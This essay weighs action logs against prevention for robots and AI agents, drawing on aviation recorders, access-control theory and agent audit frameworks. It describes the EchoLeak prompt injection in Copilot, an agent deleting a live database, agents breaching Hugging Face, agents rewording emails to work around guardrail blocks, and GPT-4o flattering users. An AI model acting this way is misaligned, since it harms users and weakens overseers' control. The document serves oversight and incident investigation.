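# Action logs for autonomous systems: what recording can and cannot do in place of prevention

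## Flight recorders and the proposal to fit them to robots and AI agents

An action log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, decided and did. The best-known example is the pair of recorders on an airliner, which investigators use to reconstruct a crash. Since 2017 a group of British researchers has argued that robots should carry the same equipment, and in 2026 several developers offered "flight recorders" for AI agents. Robots and AI agents are both autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent runs on an AI model and acts through software tools such as email, browsers or databases.

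Prevention means any measure that stops an action before it takes effect, such as a block, an approval step or a limit on access. Designers can write specific rules only against conduct they have thought of, and autonomous systems sometimes do things that nobody foresaw. Interest in logs starts from this limit, because a recorder that captures every action also captures the unforeseen ones. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test rig for AI agents that takes this approach. The rig stores the full context before each call to the model, every tool call and every change to the agent's files, and it hides the logging software from the agent. The paper cites earlier work in which complete logs revealed unexpected behaviour that overall benchmark scores can miss.

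Foreseeable failures are easily mistaken for unforeseeable ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) motivates its design with the case of a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. Anyone who gives a program permission to delete data can foresee that it may delete the wrong data. If the log shows that a guardrail (an automatic check on proposed actions) examined the command and let it through, then somebody had foreseen the danger and the prevention failed. If the log shows no guardrail, either nobody thought of the danger or somebody thought of it and did nothing, and only design documents and testimony can show which. The distinction matters because "nobody could have written a rule against it" excuses missing prevention only when nobody foresaw the danger.

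A system has traceability when an investigator can follow an outcome back through recorded steps to the actions, components and people that produced it. Accountability is a relationship between people in which one can make the other explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Writers on AI agents often treat the two as the same. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for instance, defines accountability as agent decisions staying "attributable and explainable", which is nearer to traceability. An investigator can use a log to attribute a decision to a company even if no court, regulator or customer ever makes the company answer for it. Aviation is a useful example because it has both the logs and the institutions to hold companies to account.

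### What the two recorders store

US rules require large commercial aircraft to carry both a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, retrieves their data after an accident. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the data recorder on a newly built aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed, heading and the aircraft's attitude. Some data recorders store more than 1,000, including flap position, autopilot mode and smoke alarms. The data recorder holds the last 25 hours of data.

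The voice recorder has four channels and picks up more than speech. A microphone between the pilots records engine noise, stall warnings, and clicks and pops, from which investigators can often work out engine speed or when a system failed. Older units kept 30 minutes of audio and later ones kept two hours. IEEE's *Flight recording* reports a recent move to 25 hours.

Both devices have to survive crashes that destroy the aircraft, since investigators need them most when little other evidence is left. The current standard requires them to withstand a 3,400 g impact, half an hour in a flame at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. Regulators toughened the requirements after crashes destroyed recordings. Grossi (2006), an NTSB recorder specialist, notes in the history *Aviation Recorder Overview* that the first US standard required only 100 g. Most early recorders sat near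 the cockpit or in the wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed or badly damaged the recording. In the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, raised the figure to 1,000 g and moved the recorder towards the tail.

After a crash, the NTSB takes both flight recorders to its laboratory in Washington. A committee listens to the cockpit audio and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The committee uses air traffic control tapes to fix the local time of each event. Congress forbids the NTSB to release the audio itself. The laboratory can use the flight data to build an animation of the last moments of the flight. The investigator in charge uses the transcript and flight data as one tool among many for finding the "probable cause".

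Flight recorders sometimes fail, and investigators then have to rely more on other evidence. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the flight data tape. The crew's remarks on the voice recorder pointed to a thrust reverser, the mechanism that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. The details came from fault messages in the left engine's control unit, stored on memory chips that had no crash protection. On Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before impact, and Grossi writes that this severely hampered the investigation.

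### From four traces to a thousand parameters

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made US aviation rules, first tried to require a recorder after a run of crashes in the early 1940s. No suitable device existed, and the board withdrew the rule in 1944. It issued another in 1947 and withdrew that one too. The rule that lasted dates from 1957 and gave airlines until 1 July 1958 to fit larger high-flying aircraft with a crash-protected recorder that plotted altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. Styli scratched the traces on metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so an entire accident might occupy a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Grossi judged that the early data could at best establish what had happened, with no great certainty about why.

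Voice recorders followed in 1966 and 1967. In 1972 the FAA required digital recorders with more parameters, but only on aircraft types certified after September 1969, so a newly built Boeing 737 could still fly under the 1957 rules. Investigators kept asking for better equipment, and the FAA repeatedly refused, citing cost.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave way in 1987 and 1988, after several prominent accidents. Its review of accident and incident files from 1983 to early 1986, reported in *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, had found that 37 foil recorders, or 48 per cent, had at least one parameter that was malfunctioning before the event. Two fatal 737 crashes then led the NTSB to ask for records of the pilots' control inputs and the movements of the control surfaces. A 1997 rule required most of what the NTSB had requested. Older airliners had to add parameters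 by August 2001, and aircraft built after August 2002 had to record all 88. The two agencies still disagree over cockpit video, which the NTSB wants. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* lists privacy, security and cost among the FAA's reasons for not requiring it.

Recording still needs some foresight, because somebody has to choose which parameters to record. For decades, the people choosing them for flight recorders left out data that investigators later needed. The first recorders for robots and AI agents will probably have the same problem.

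### The ethical black box

Road vehicles were next to get recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that event data recorders in cars and lorries are the largest use of the technology outside aviation and have had a published IEEE standard since 2004. A car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds of data. *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* (McKendrick, 2022) reported that by March 2022 the NTSB was pressing manufacturers to put standardised recorders in autonomous vehicles.

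In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. They claimed that the box would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and so an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility. They also argued that robots would be unlikely to win public trust without the transparency it would provide. Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute explains that the box is called "ethical" because the project considers it irresponsible to deploy social robots (robots that interact with people) without one. In Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021), Winfield extended the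 demand to "all robots (and AIs)".

What would such a box hold? Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, work it out for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The box would store:

- sampled camera images, microphone audio, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen
- the commands to the motors and the sampled positions of the joints
- the robot's speech and screen output
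- battery level, network status and position in the room
- the high-level decisions of the robot's AI

The box would overwrite its oldest data when full, like an aircraft recorder. Under the later draft standard, it should ideally also record the reasons for decisions, and data should flow only from the robot to the box, so that the box cannot affect the robot's operation.

The claim about investigation is the better supported of the two, and the 2020 paper's worked example shows how far a recorder can help. In this fictional case, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The box records repeated losses of connection to the home's central hub, erroneous sensor data and the robot's spoken requests for help with the connection, though no trace of the fall. Without those entries, the team could hardly explain why the robot raised no alarm. But they learn the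 likely reason for the bad sensor data, regular wiping with disinfectant, from an interview with the cleaner. Keri Grieman, a researcher on the same project, calls the recorder a potential "built-in witness" in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, and adds that people still have to interpret its data. The group has also staged accidents with volunteers. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteer investigators weighed witness interviews alongside the box's data. Such exercises can test a procedure, but they cannot show how often real investigations would fail without a box.

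The claim about trust is a forecast of public opinion, and the mock accidents provide no evidence about it. Aviation history gives it some indirect support. Grossi writes that the industry understood as early as the 1940s that it needed public confidence, which depended on quick and accurate findings about every mishap. By this account, passengers trust the findings, which the recorder helps to produce. A recorder whose data never left the manufacturer might earn very little trust.

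### Flight recorders for AI agents

In March 2026 the security company Vorlon announced a product called AI Agent Flight Recorder. The company says the product captures every agent action across a customer's applications (Help Net Security, *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents*, 2026). *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" that seals each agent run into a set of files for later inspection or replay.

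The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues has the clearest specification. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which guardrails checked the proposal and the result of each check, whether a human approved, what command ran, and what changed as a result. It also stores the information the agent used, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. These records would answer most of the questions about the deleted database. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that every event reaches the recorder.

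The analogy is loose because an aircraft recorder has to survive fire and impact, while an agent's log mainly has to withstand tampering by the people and programs with access to it. Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a flight recorder is valuable because parties other than the operator build it, seal it and control its opening. He writes that an agent's own signed log is more like a logbook that the crew keeps.

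### What aviation has besides the device

Custody of flight recorders is one part of a larger system. Airlines must by law carry recorders, which store data in a common format. An independent body reads the data, and regulators can then require changes across the whole fleet. Recorders for robots and AI agents exist as prototypes and products, but little of the rest of this system exists for them.

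Requirements to fit recorders are only beginning to appear. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues still hoped regulators would require them in social robots. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes guidance for developers to build the logging and for deployers to configure and protect it. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source agent log, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) that vendors adopt such tools "because it closes deals" and that pressure from mandates is "just starting to form". He points to questions from insurers and to AIUC-1, a standard that now requires tamper-evident logging. The article also mentions record-keeping language in the EU AI Act.

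AI agents have, if anything, too many recording formats. Industry standards define the data stream of an aircraft recorder, regardless of manufacturer. Social robots have had a draft open standard since 2022. Agents have a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, as well as Kuan's format, NovaFabric's and several others.

The largest gap is the lack of an investigating body. In aviation, the NTSB takes the recorders and investigates to improve safety, leaving blame to others. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent for social robots and doubted that the British care and workplace regulators had the expertise to investigate. By then the NTSB had investigated five accidents with autonomous vehicles, but investigators in such cases needed the manufacturer's help to access the vehicle's proprietary data. For AI agents, Bindschaedler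 and colleagues leave access to the underlying evidence to an agreement between the operator and its counterparties or regulator. Even a victim with good reason to investigate may have few records to examine. After AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, its responders could retrieve only some of the logs, according to Kuan's summary in Help Net Security of the company's own write-up.

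A fleet of AI agents should be easier to update than a fleet of aircraft. The FAA gave airlines four years to retrofit their older aircraft, whereas the provider of an AI model can change the model behind thousands of agents without modifying the agents themselves. This can also make a failure harder to investigate, because the provider may have already replaced the version that failed by the time an investigator wants to rerun it. A model's name may not always refer to the same underlying model, so the rig in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports.

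## The argument for recording actions instead of preventing them

Aircraft carry recorders as well as fire extinguishers, and nobody proposes to remove the extinguishers because the recorder would capture the fire. For robots and AI agents, one line of argument does point that way: let the system act, record everything and deal with the bad acts afterwards. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

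1. Designers cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do.
2. Blocking whatever might go wrong also blocks much that is useful.
3. A complete record lets investigators establish what happened.
4. What investigators establish lets others hold someone to account.
5. Holding someone to account repairs the harm and makes it less likely to recur.
6. The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

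Premises 1 and 2 are reasons against prevention, premises 3 to 5 are reasons for recording, and premise 6 connects the two groups. Someone could accept the first five premises and still favour prevention, because even a flawless investigation into a death cannot help the person who died.

Premise 3 depends on what the log contains, whether anyone could have altered it, and what it can show about causes. Each has its own section below. The section on responsibility tests premise 4, and the section on when a record can stand in for prevention covers premises 5 and 6. That leaves the two premises against prevention.

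### How much testing can rule out

Testing may still reveal a failure that the designer has not thought of. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive before a test could show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do.

In 2013 road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, so that F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through the mile without one R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, then a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has a probability of Rⁿ of covering n miles without a death. A clean record is convincing only if such a car would have been unlikely to achieve it. The confidence C that a clean record provides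 is therefore

C = 1 − Rⁿ

and solving for the number of miles gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, the test distance is n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. Putting that figure into the first formula gives a confidence of 1.4%. Average human drivers would cover the same distance without a death more than 98 times out of 100.

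The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles by the same method. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and for that rate the formula gives just under 4 million miles, or about nine weeks for the same cars.

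Experience since then fits this pattern. By its own figures, the driverless taxi company Waymo has had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The second figure implies about three such crashes where the human benchmark predicts 38. Three crashes are too few to estimate a separate death rate. Waymo could collect evidence on this scale only by putting its cars on public roads and counting the crashes.

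The calculation is about how often a failure happens, while premise 1 is about whether anyone foresaw it. Everyone can foresee, for example, that a self-driving car may hit a pedestrian. But the formula also applies to failures nobody foresaw. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10 million miles of testing. If a car has a thousand different behaviours that rare, one of them will appear every 100,000 miles on average, and testers who have driven 10 million miles will still have missed about 900 of them.

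An AI agent can work through test tasks much faster than a car can drive test miles, so running enough trials is less of an obstacle. Making the tests resemble actual use is harder. People give agents tasks that no tester tried, and when a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the clean record applies only to the old model.

Premise 1 looks true, but it does not follow that developers should release their systems and keep good records. Kalra and Paddock did not draw that conclusion. They called for better methods than test-driving and for regulation that adapts as the technology changes, and they expected some uncertainty to remain even then. The premise also covers fewer incidents than one might assume. The Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases developers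 lacked a reason to use the methods, so it recommends stronger incentives and accountability.

### Limits that need no forecast

A limit can stop an act that nobody foresaw. An agent with a spending cap of £200 cannot lose £10,000, whether the cause is a misread invoice, a fraudster's hidden instructions or something nobody has thought of yet, and an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it. To set limits like these, a designer has to know what the organisation must not lose, but not how the agent might lose it.

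Computer security has relied on limiting access from the start. Butler Lampson, who helped develop the theory of access control (rules for who may do what to which data), treats isolation as the basis for any security. His *Perspectives on Security* (2015) lists forms of isolation ranging from the sandbox around a program in a web browser to a computer with no network connection. For AI agents, the Singapore Consensus lists "least privilege" first among its ten principles, meaning that an agent should have no more access than its task requires. It also cites Anthropic's advice to run agents that operate a computer inside a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) with minimal privileges.

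General limits have two weaknesses. Every method of isolation on Lampson's list has had bugs, and an agent can do harm using only the access it needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Reading records and sending email may both be part of that agent's job. The company could forbid the agent to email anyone outside the firm, but then it could not answer customers.

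Premise 1 is therefore not enough to support the argument on its own, because general limits can cap the damage even from acts that nobody predicted. The case for dropping those limits as well depends on premise 2, that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

### The cost of blocking

Povey (1999) complained in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely take account of the risk of refusing access. His example is an employee who comes in early to meet a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The system administrator can't be found. Normally nobody would want an ordinary user to edit the configuration file, but refusing this employee means a missed deadline. The administrator could not have prepared an exception, because nobody expected to need one. Premise 1 thus also applies to the people who write the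 blocks, who can foresee neither every harmful act nor every legitimate need.

Povey sorted actions into three groups. The rules explicitly allow "legitimate" actions and forbid "dangerous" ones. "Questionable" actions fall in between, because they may be proper but require access the user does not normally have. A conventional system, which Povey called pessimistic, refuses them. His optimistic system allows and logs them, and an administrator later decides whether they were reasonable. The approach became known as optimistic security.

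The argument rests on three assumptions: users are generally trustworthy, they seldom need to do anything questionable, and the administrator can repair the damage when they misuse the freedom to do so. Povey built the third assumption into the system's rules. A questionable action may run only if someone has certified a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also record everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action in an append-only log, which users can add to but not rewrite. He built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that could undo changes to files but still prevented users from performing dangerous actions.

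Povey's proposal is much narrower than letting the system act and recording everything. He kept strict controls for accounting systems, where he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of flexibility, and recommended the optimistic approach for collaborative and urgent work such as health care. Even there it suits some actions better than others, since an administrator can restore an altered patient record but cannot undo the disclosure of one. His assumptions also need checking before anyone applies them to AI agents, because an employee may need to fix the printer once a year, while an agent could attempt questionable actions all day, and a person would have to review them.

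Strict blocks can also end up weakening security. Users see security as a burden, and when it is hard to use they ignore it or work around it. Lampson argued in *Usable Security* (2009) that they were probably right to do so, given how poor the tools were. If an organisation forces them to comply, they get less useful work done. In his 2015 talk, Lampson added that access control stops people from working, so they relax it, usually too much, and nobody notices until there is a disaster. Something similar may be happening with agents. The Singapore Consensus reports that Huawei Cloud had to warn users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

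Lampson and Povey argued from experience and example, and neither measured how much useful work blocking prevents. Nian and colleagues report one of the few relevant measurements for AI agents. They tested Aegis, a program that inspects each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%) and added a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also stopped all 48 attacks in the test.

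Those figures make blocking seem only slightly disruptive, though more so over a long task. If each harmless action has a 1.2% chance of triggering a false alarm, an agent that takes 50 such actions has a 45% chance of triggering at least one. The harmless actions in the test were also routine ones, such as reading files and querying databases, so the test does not cover the unusual but justified requests that concerned Povey. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, 48 successes in a row support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that Aegis misses fewer than about 6% of attacks. Even that assumes that the 48 attacks, which the researchers selected, are typical of what attackers will try.

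Premise 2 is therefore true of some blocks and false of others. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes a balance between too little access, which amounts to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, and too much, which invites breaches. The need for this balance is a reason to choose blocks carefully but not to abandon them.

### Controlling use instead of access

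Povey worried that blocks stop too much, whereas Weitzner and colleagues, in *Information Accountability* (2008), worried that blocks on the flow of personal information no longer worked. People copy information easily, and companies can infer private facts from public ones, so restricting access to one copy doesn't keep the information private. They proposed letting information flow more freely, logging how people use it and penalising misuse.

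Weitzner and colleagues give the example of Alice, the mother of a three-year-old with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about the illness, searches the web and joins online groups for parents. She then applies for a job and is rejected. She suspects that a background check found her online activity and marked her as a likely source of high health costs. Weitzner and colleagues locate the harm in the employer's decision to reject her, whereas a regulator focused on secrecy would ask which website leaked the information. Alice may well want other parents to know of her interest, and if she had to hide it to protect her job prospects, she would lose part of her freedom to associate with them. Premise 2 applies here too, in a case where the block does not even provide the protection.

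Weitzner and colleagues based their proposal on the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Credit bureaus may collect a great deal of data about people, but lenders and employers may use the resulting reports only for decisions about credit or employment. Anyone who refuses a loan or a job because of a report must justify the decision with specific data from it. Consumers can see their data and demand corrections, and a bureau that fails to correct an error faces stiff financial penalties. Weitzner and colleagues wanted computer systems to support the same arrangement for other kinds of data by logging each use and checking the logs against the rules.

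They judged the Act a success over some 40 years, though they offered no measurements. Much of its force comes not from the record but from naming forbidden uses in advance, giving the affected person a right to see the data, and attaching penalties. Alice only suspects what happened to her, and she would learn nothing more from a log that her would-be employer kept to itself.

The Act also applies to decisions that someone can reconsider. The disclosure of Alice's reading habits harms her through an employer's decision to reject her, and the employer can be made to explain and reconsider that decision. When an AI agent deletes a database, the deletion is itself the harm, so there is no later decision to reconsider.

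### Replacement, fallback or layer

People who recommend logging may be claiming that it can replace prevention, that it is a fallback for cases where preventive rules fail or someone has good reason to set them aside, or that it is one layer of protection among several. These claims are listed from strongest to weakest, and evidence for the weaker two does not establish the first.

Lampson comes closest to claiming that recording can replace prevention. The abstract of his talk *Retroactive Security* (2013) begins, "It's time to change the way we think about computer security", and proposes dealing with breaches after they happen instead of trying to prevent them. He argued that burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail, and that the financial system is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. A Bristol cryptography blog post about an earlier version of the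 talk, also called *Retroactive Security* (2012), reports that the audience of security researchers listened with "a fair degree of astonishment".

Yet the same abstract says that access control "is still needed", in a coarser form that would be more reliable and less intrusive. Lampson objected to the search for perfect, finely graded permissions. His financial example is also open to dispute, because Povey chose finance as the field where prevention should stay strict. Both are partly right, since banks reverse mistaken transfers and also restrict who can make them. No serious author seems to argue that recording should replace prevention in every case.

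Povey himself makes the fallback claim. His log is for situations the ordinary rules don't cover, and he expected strict and optimistic controls to exist side by side. Emergencies are the clearest case. *Auditable Restoration of Distributed Programs* (Hajisheykhi, Roohitavaf and Kulkarni, 2015) starts from conflicting requirements, such as keeping a facility physically secure while letting firefighters in. Some organisations use an emergency override, often called break-glass access, which lets people bypass the normal limits subject to later review. One version allows unlimited access and relies on the log to deter abuse. Hajisheykhi and colleagues did not find this fully satisfactory, and their own design keeps much of the prevention in place during the emergency. Every computer in the network is notified of the override, so that the others can offer emergency services while protecting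 more sensitive information. Only an authorised computer can start the return to normal, and only after all the others have been notified.

Recent work on AI agents mostly treats recording as one layer of protection alongside prevention. The Singapore Consensus lists auditability as one of its ten principles, together with least privilege, human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. Auditability here means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The document also argues that growing misuse and malfunction have shown prevention alone to be insufficient, so it puts new weight on coping with harm after it occurs, without reducing the role of prevention.

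Nian and colleagues reject the choice between blocking and recording. A program such as Aegis, which sits between the agent and its tools, can do both, writing a signed record of each action as it decides whether to allow it. Their central thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That thesis makes a good record necessary for accountability, but the six-premise argument works only if a good record is also sufficient.

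The three claims also differ in how much harm people would have to tolerate under each. Logging as one layer among several can be worth having even if premises 2 and 6 are false, because it doesn't replace another safeguard. If logging is a fallback, premise 6 has to hold only for the acts that the rules do not block, but if logging fully replaces prevention, the premise has to hold for everything the system can do, including its worst possible act.

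In practice, the choice between recording and preventing is often made one safeguard at a time. OpenAI's guidance on agents, which the Singapore Consensus cites, recommends giving users a ledger of what the agent has done, so that they can check its work without the delay of approving every step. The ledger replaces one preventive measure, the approval step, and the system can keep its other limits. This works well for a badly worded calendar entry, which the user can correct after seeing the ledger, but not for an email to the wrong person, which has already been sent by then.

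## What a complete action log has to contain

The third premise of the argument assumes a complete record, one that includes every relevant event. The instruction "log everything" is too vague for a programmer to build a logger that produces one. Suppose an agent retrieves 400 passages of text, discards 380 of them, calls three tools, retries one call after a timeout and returns an answer. Its developer has to decide whether to keep the discarded passages, whether to store the contents of each call or only its name, and whether to record which version of the model answered. The example comes from a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a 2026 tutorial on AI records as legal evidence. The essay points out that people make these choices with debugging, cost and speed in mind, months or years before anyone disputes what the agent did.

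### The fields in a robot's black box

Winfield and colleagues' 2022 draft standard for social robots specifies the fields of an "ethical black box", which holds three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest, called "robot data", record what the robot sensed and did. The box has a fixed number of slots for these records and starts again at slot 1 when the last is full.

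Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?" They note that a robot that read its own box to find the answer would break the rule that data flows only from robot to box.

The draft lists 18 fields for a robot data record. Only two are compulsory: the time on the robot's clock and a checksum, a number that helps to detect corrupted data. On a literal reading, a box that stored little more than the time would therefore comply. Motor positions, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's replies are all optional, as is the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. The manufacturer or operator chooses what each numeric decision code means, and the box stores an empty string if the robot has no reason to report.

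It makes sense for most fields to be optional, since a standard for all social robots cannot require pictures from a robot without a camera. But this does not justify making the decision field optional, because every robot the standard covers makes decisions. The draft also makes the network field optional, although entries about lost network connections provided much of the explanation for the fictional accident with the care robot.

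The timing of the entries also limits what they can show. By default the box would record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, a camera image every ten, and commands as they arrive. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre between motor readings and five metres between pictures. The draft sets no minimum capacity, and one of its examples describes a box with 400 robot data records, which would cover only about 11 minutes at the default rates.

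Winfield described his first attempt at the software on Robohub in 2021, and it shows how such omissions happen. He wrote a specification for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, with fields for two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery and one decision code. He acknowledged in a code comment that the robot also has an accelerometer and a camera, "but this will do for now". He mentioned that he could add the reason for a decision. This was a demonstration, as he said, but a manufacturer in a hurry could easily ship a robot that logs only the same fields.

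### What investigators need from an AI agent

Winfield and colleagues listed the data that each part of a robot could provide. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information needed to test each one.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors arise in a particular use and include ambiguous requests, unavailable tools and web pages with malicious text. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked an input, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for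 observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

| Information | What it includes | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text the agent read, reasoning traces, actions, and the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | All three groups, depending on the entry |
| System documentation and access | Design documents, change logs, exact version and settings, access to the model | Mainly system factors; the settings and access also let investigators rerun the incident, which can test all three |
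| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual factors |

The activity log is the part that most people would call the log. Among its entries, a user's prompt helps to test only contextual factors, while the agent's actions and its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) can help to test factors in all three groups. A later section covers whether reasoning traces are accurate.

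Even a perfect activity log would leave out some causes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. Conversation logs could show the flattery but not its cause, which OpenAI said may have been the combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Investigators could form that hypothesis only from a record of the changes. Similarly, if an agent works through a web browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

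Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's email and files. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues could identify a likely cause in each group from public information. The scaffolding let the malicious text in and the confidential data out. The attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is harder to determine. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of where each piece of text came from would probably help in the first case but do little in the second.

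To find out which it was, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning trace, and documentation of its defences before and after Microsoft's fix. Ezell and colleagues do not expect companies to publish all this. They propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and that developers keep the full versions for investigators who ask. The public advisories on EchoLeak lacked this material, so outsiders cannot tell from this case whether the proposed list would be enough.

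### Rules that a log cannot check

An investigator may also want to know whether an agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions, which they call dimensions, that a log must meet before an auditor can give a defensible answer:

- Action recoverability means that the auditor can reconstruct each relevant action. A log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the result covers the action without making it recoverable.
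- Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes the steps around an action, such as retries and approvals. Suppose a guardrail blocks an email, the agent rewords it and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working around a block.
- Policy checkability means that the log contains enough to determine mechanically whether the agent obeyed a given rule.
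- Responsibility attribution means that the auditor can trace an action back to whoever started it. If one agent delegates a task to another, a log of the second agent's calls alone breaks the chain.
- Evidence integrity means that the auditor can trust the record, which is the subject of the next section.

Nian and colleagues define measures for each dimension. For actions, they measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of necessary fields that are recorded for each logged action. A log can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. For the lifecycle, they count the missing phases and add up their length, because a missing phase may contain a single step or a thousand. They do not say what score is good enough, and they have not yet applied all five dimensions to a single working system.

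Their most useful result concerns policy checkability. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule. Let s₁ to sₙ be the steps that could provide evidence about it, including any approval steps, and let R(s) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log. The auditor can decide whether the agent complied only if

F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

A log can show whether a system followed a rule only if every field the rule needs appears somewhere in the relevant entries. If a field is missing from all of them, the rule is undecidable, meaning that the log cannot show whether the system followed it. Logging more events with the same fields does not supply the missing one.

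Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email that its agent sends to a customer. The agent sends 10,000 emails, and the log records the time, sender, recipient, full text and attachments of each one, but not whether anyone approved it. An auditor could reconstruct every email but could not tell from the log whether a person had approved all of them, some or none. Logging another 10,000 emails in the same format would not help.

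Adding a field for the approver's name and the time of approval mostly solves the problem. If 60 of the next 10,000 entries leave the field blank, perhaps nobody approved those emails or the approval software failed to report to the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and suggest that the log may need explicit markers for when each phase starts and ends. The company could likewise have the software write "no approval requested" instead of leaving a blank. A name and a time still cannot show whether the approver read the email. The ComplexDiscovery essay notes that this would require recording how long the request was in front of them.

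Nian and colleagues say that their proposition "is not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field. It is also slightly too strong. For example, a rule might let the agent email only existing customers, and only with approval. If the log has no approval data, an auditor cannot confirm that an email complied. But an email to someone who is not a customer breaks the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the auditor can still prove that violation from the log.

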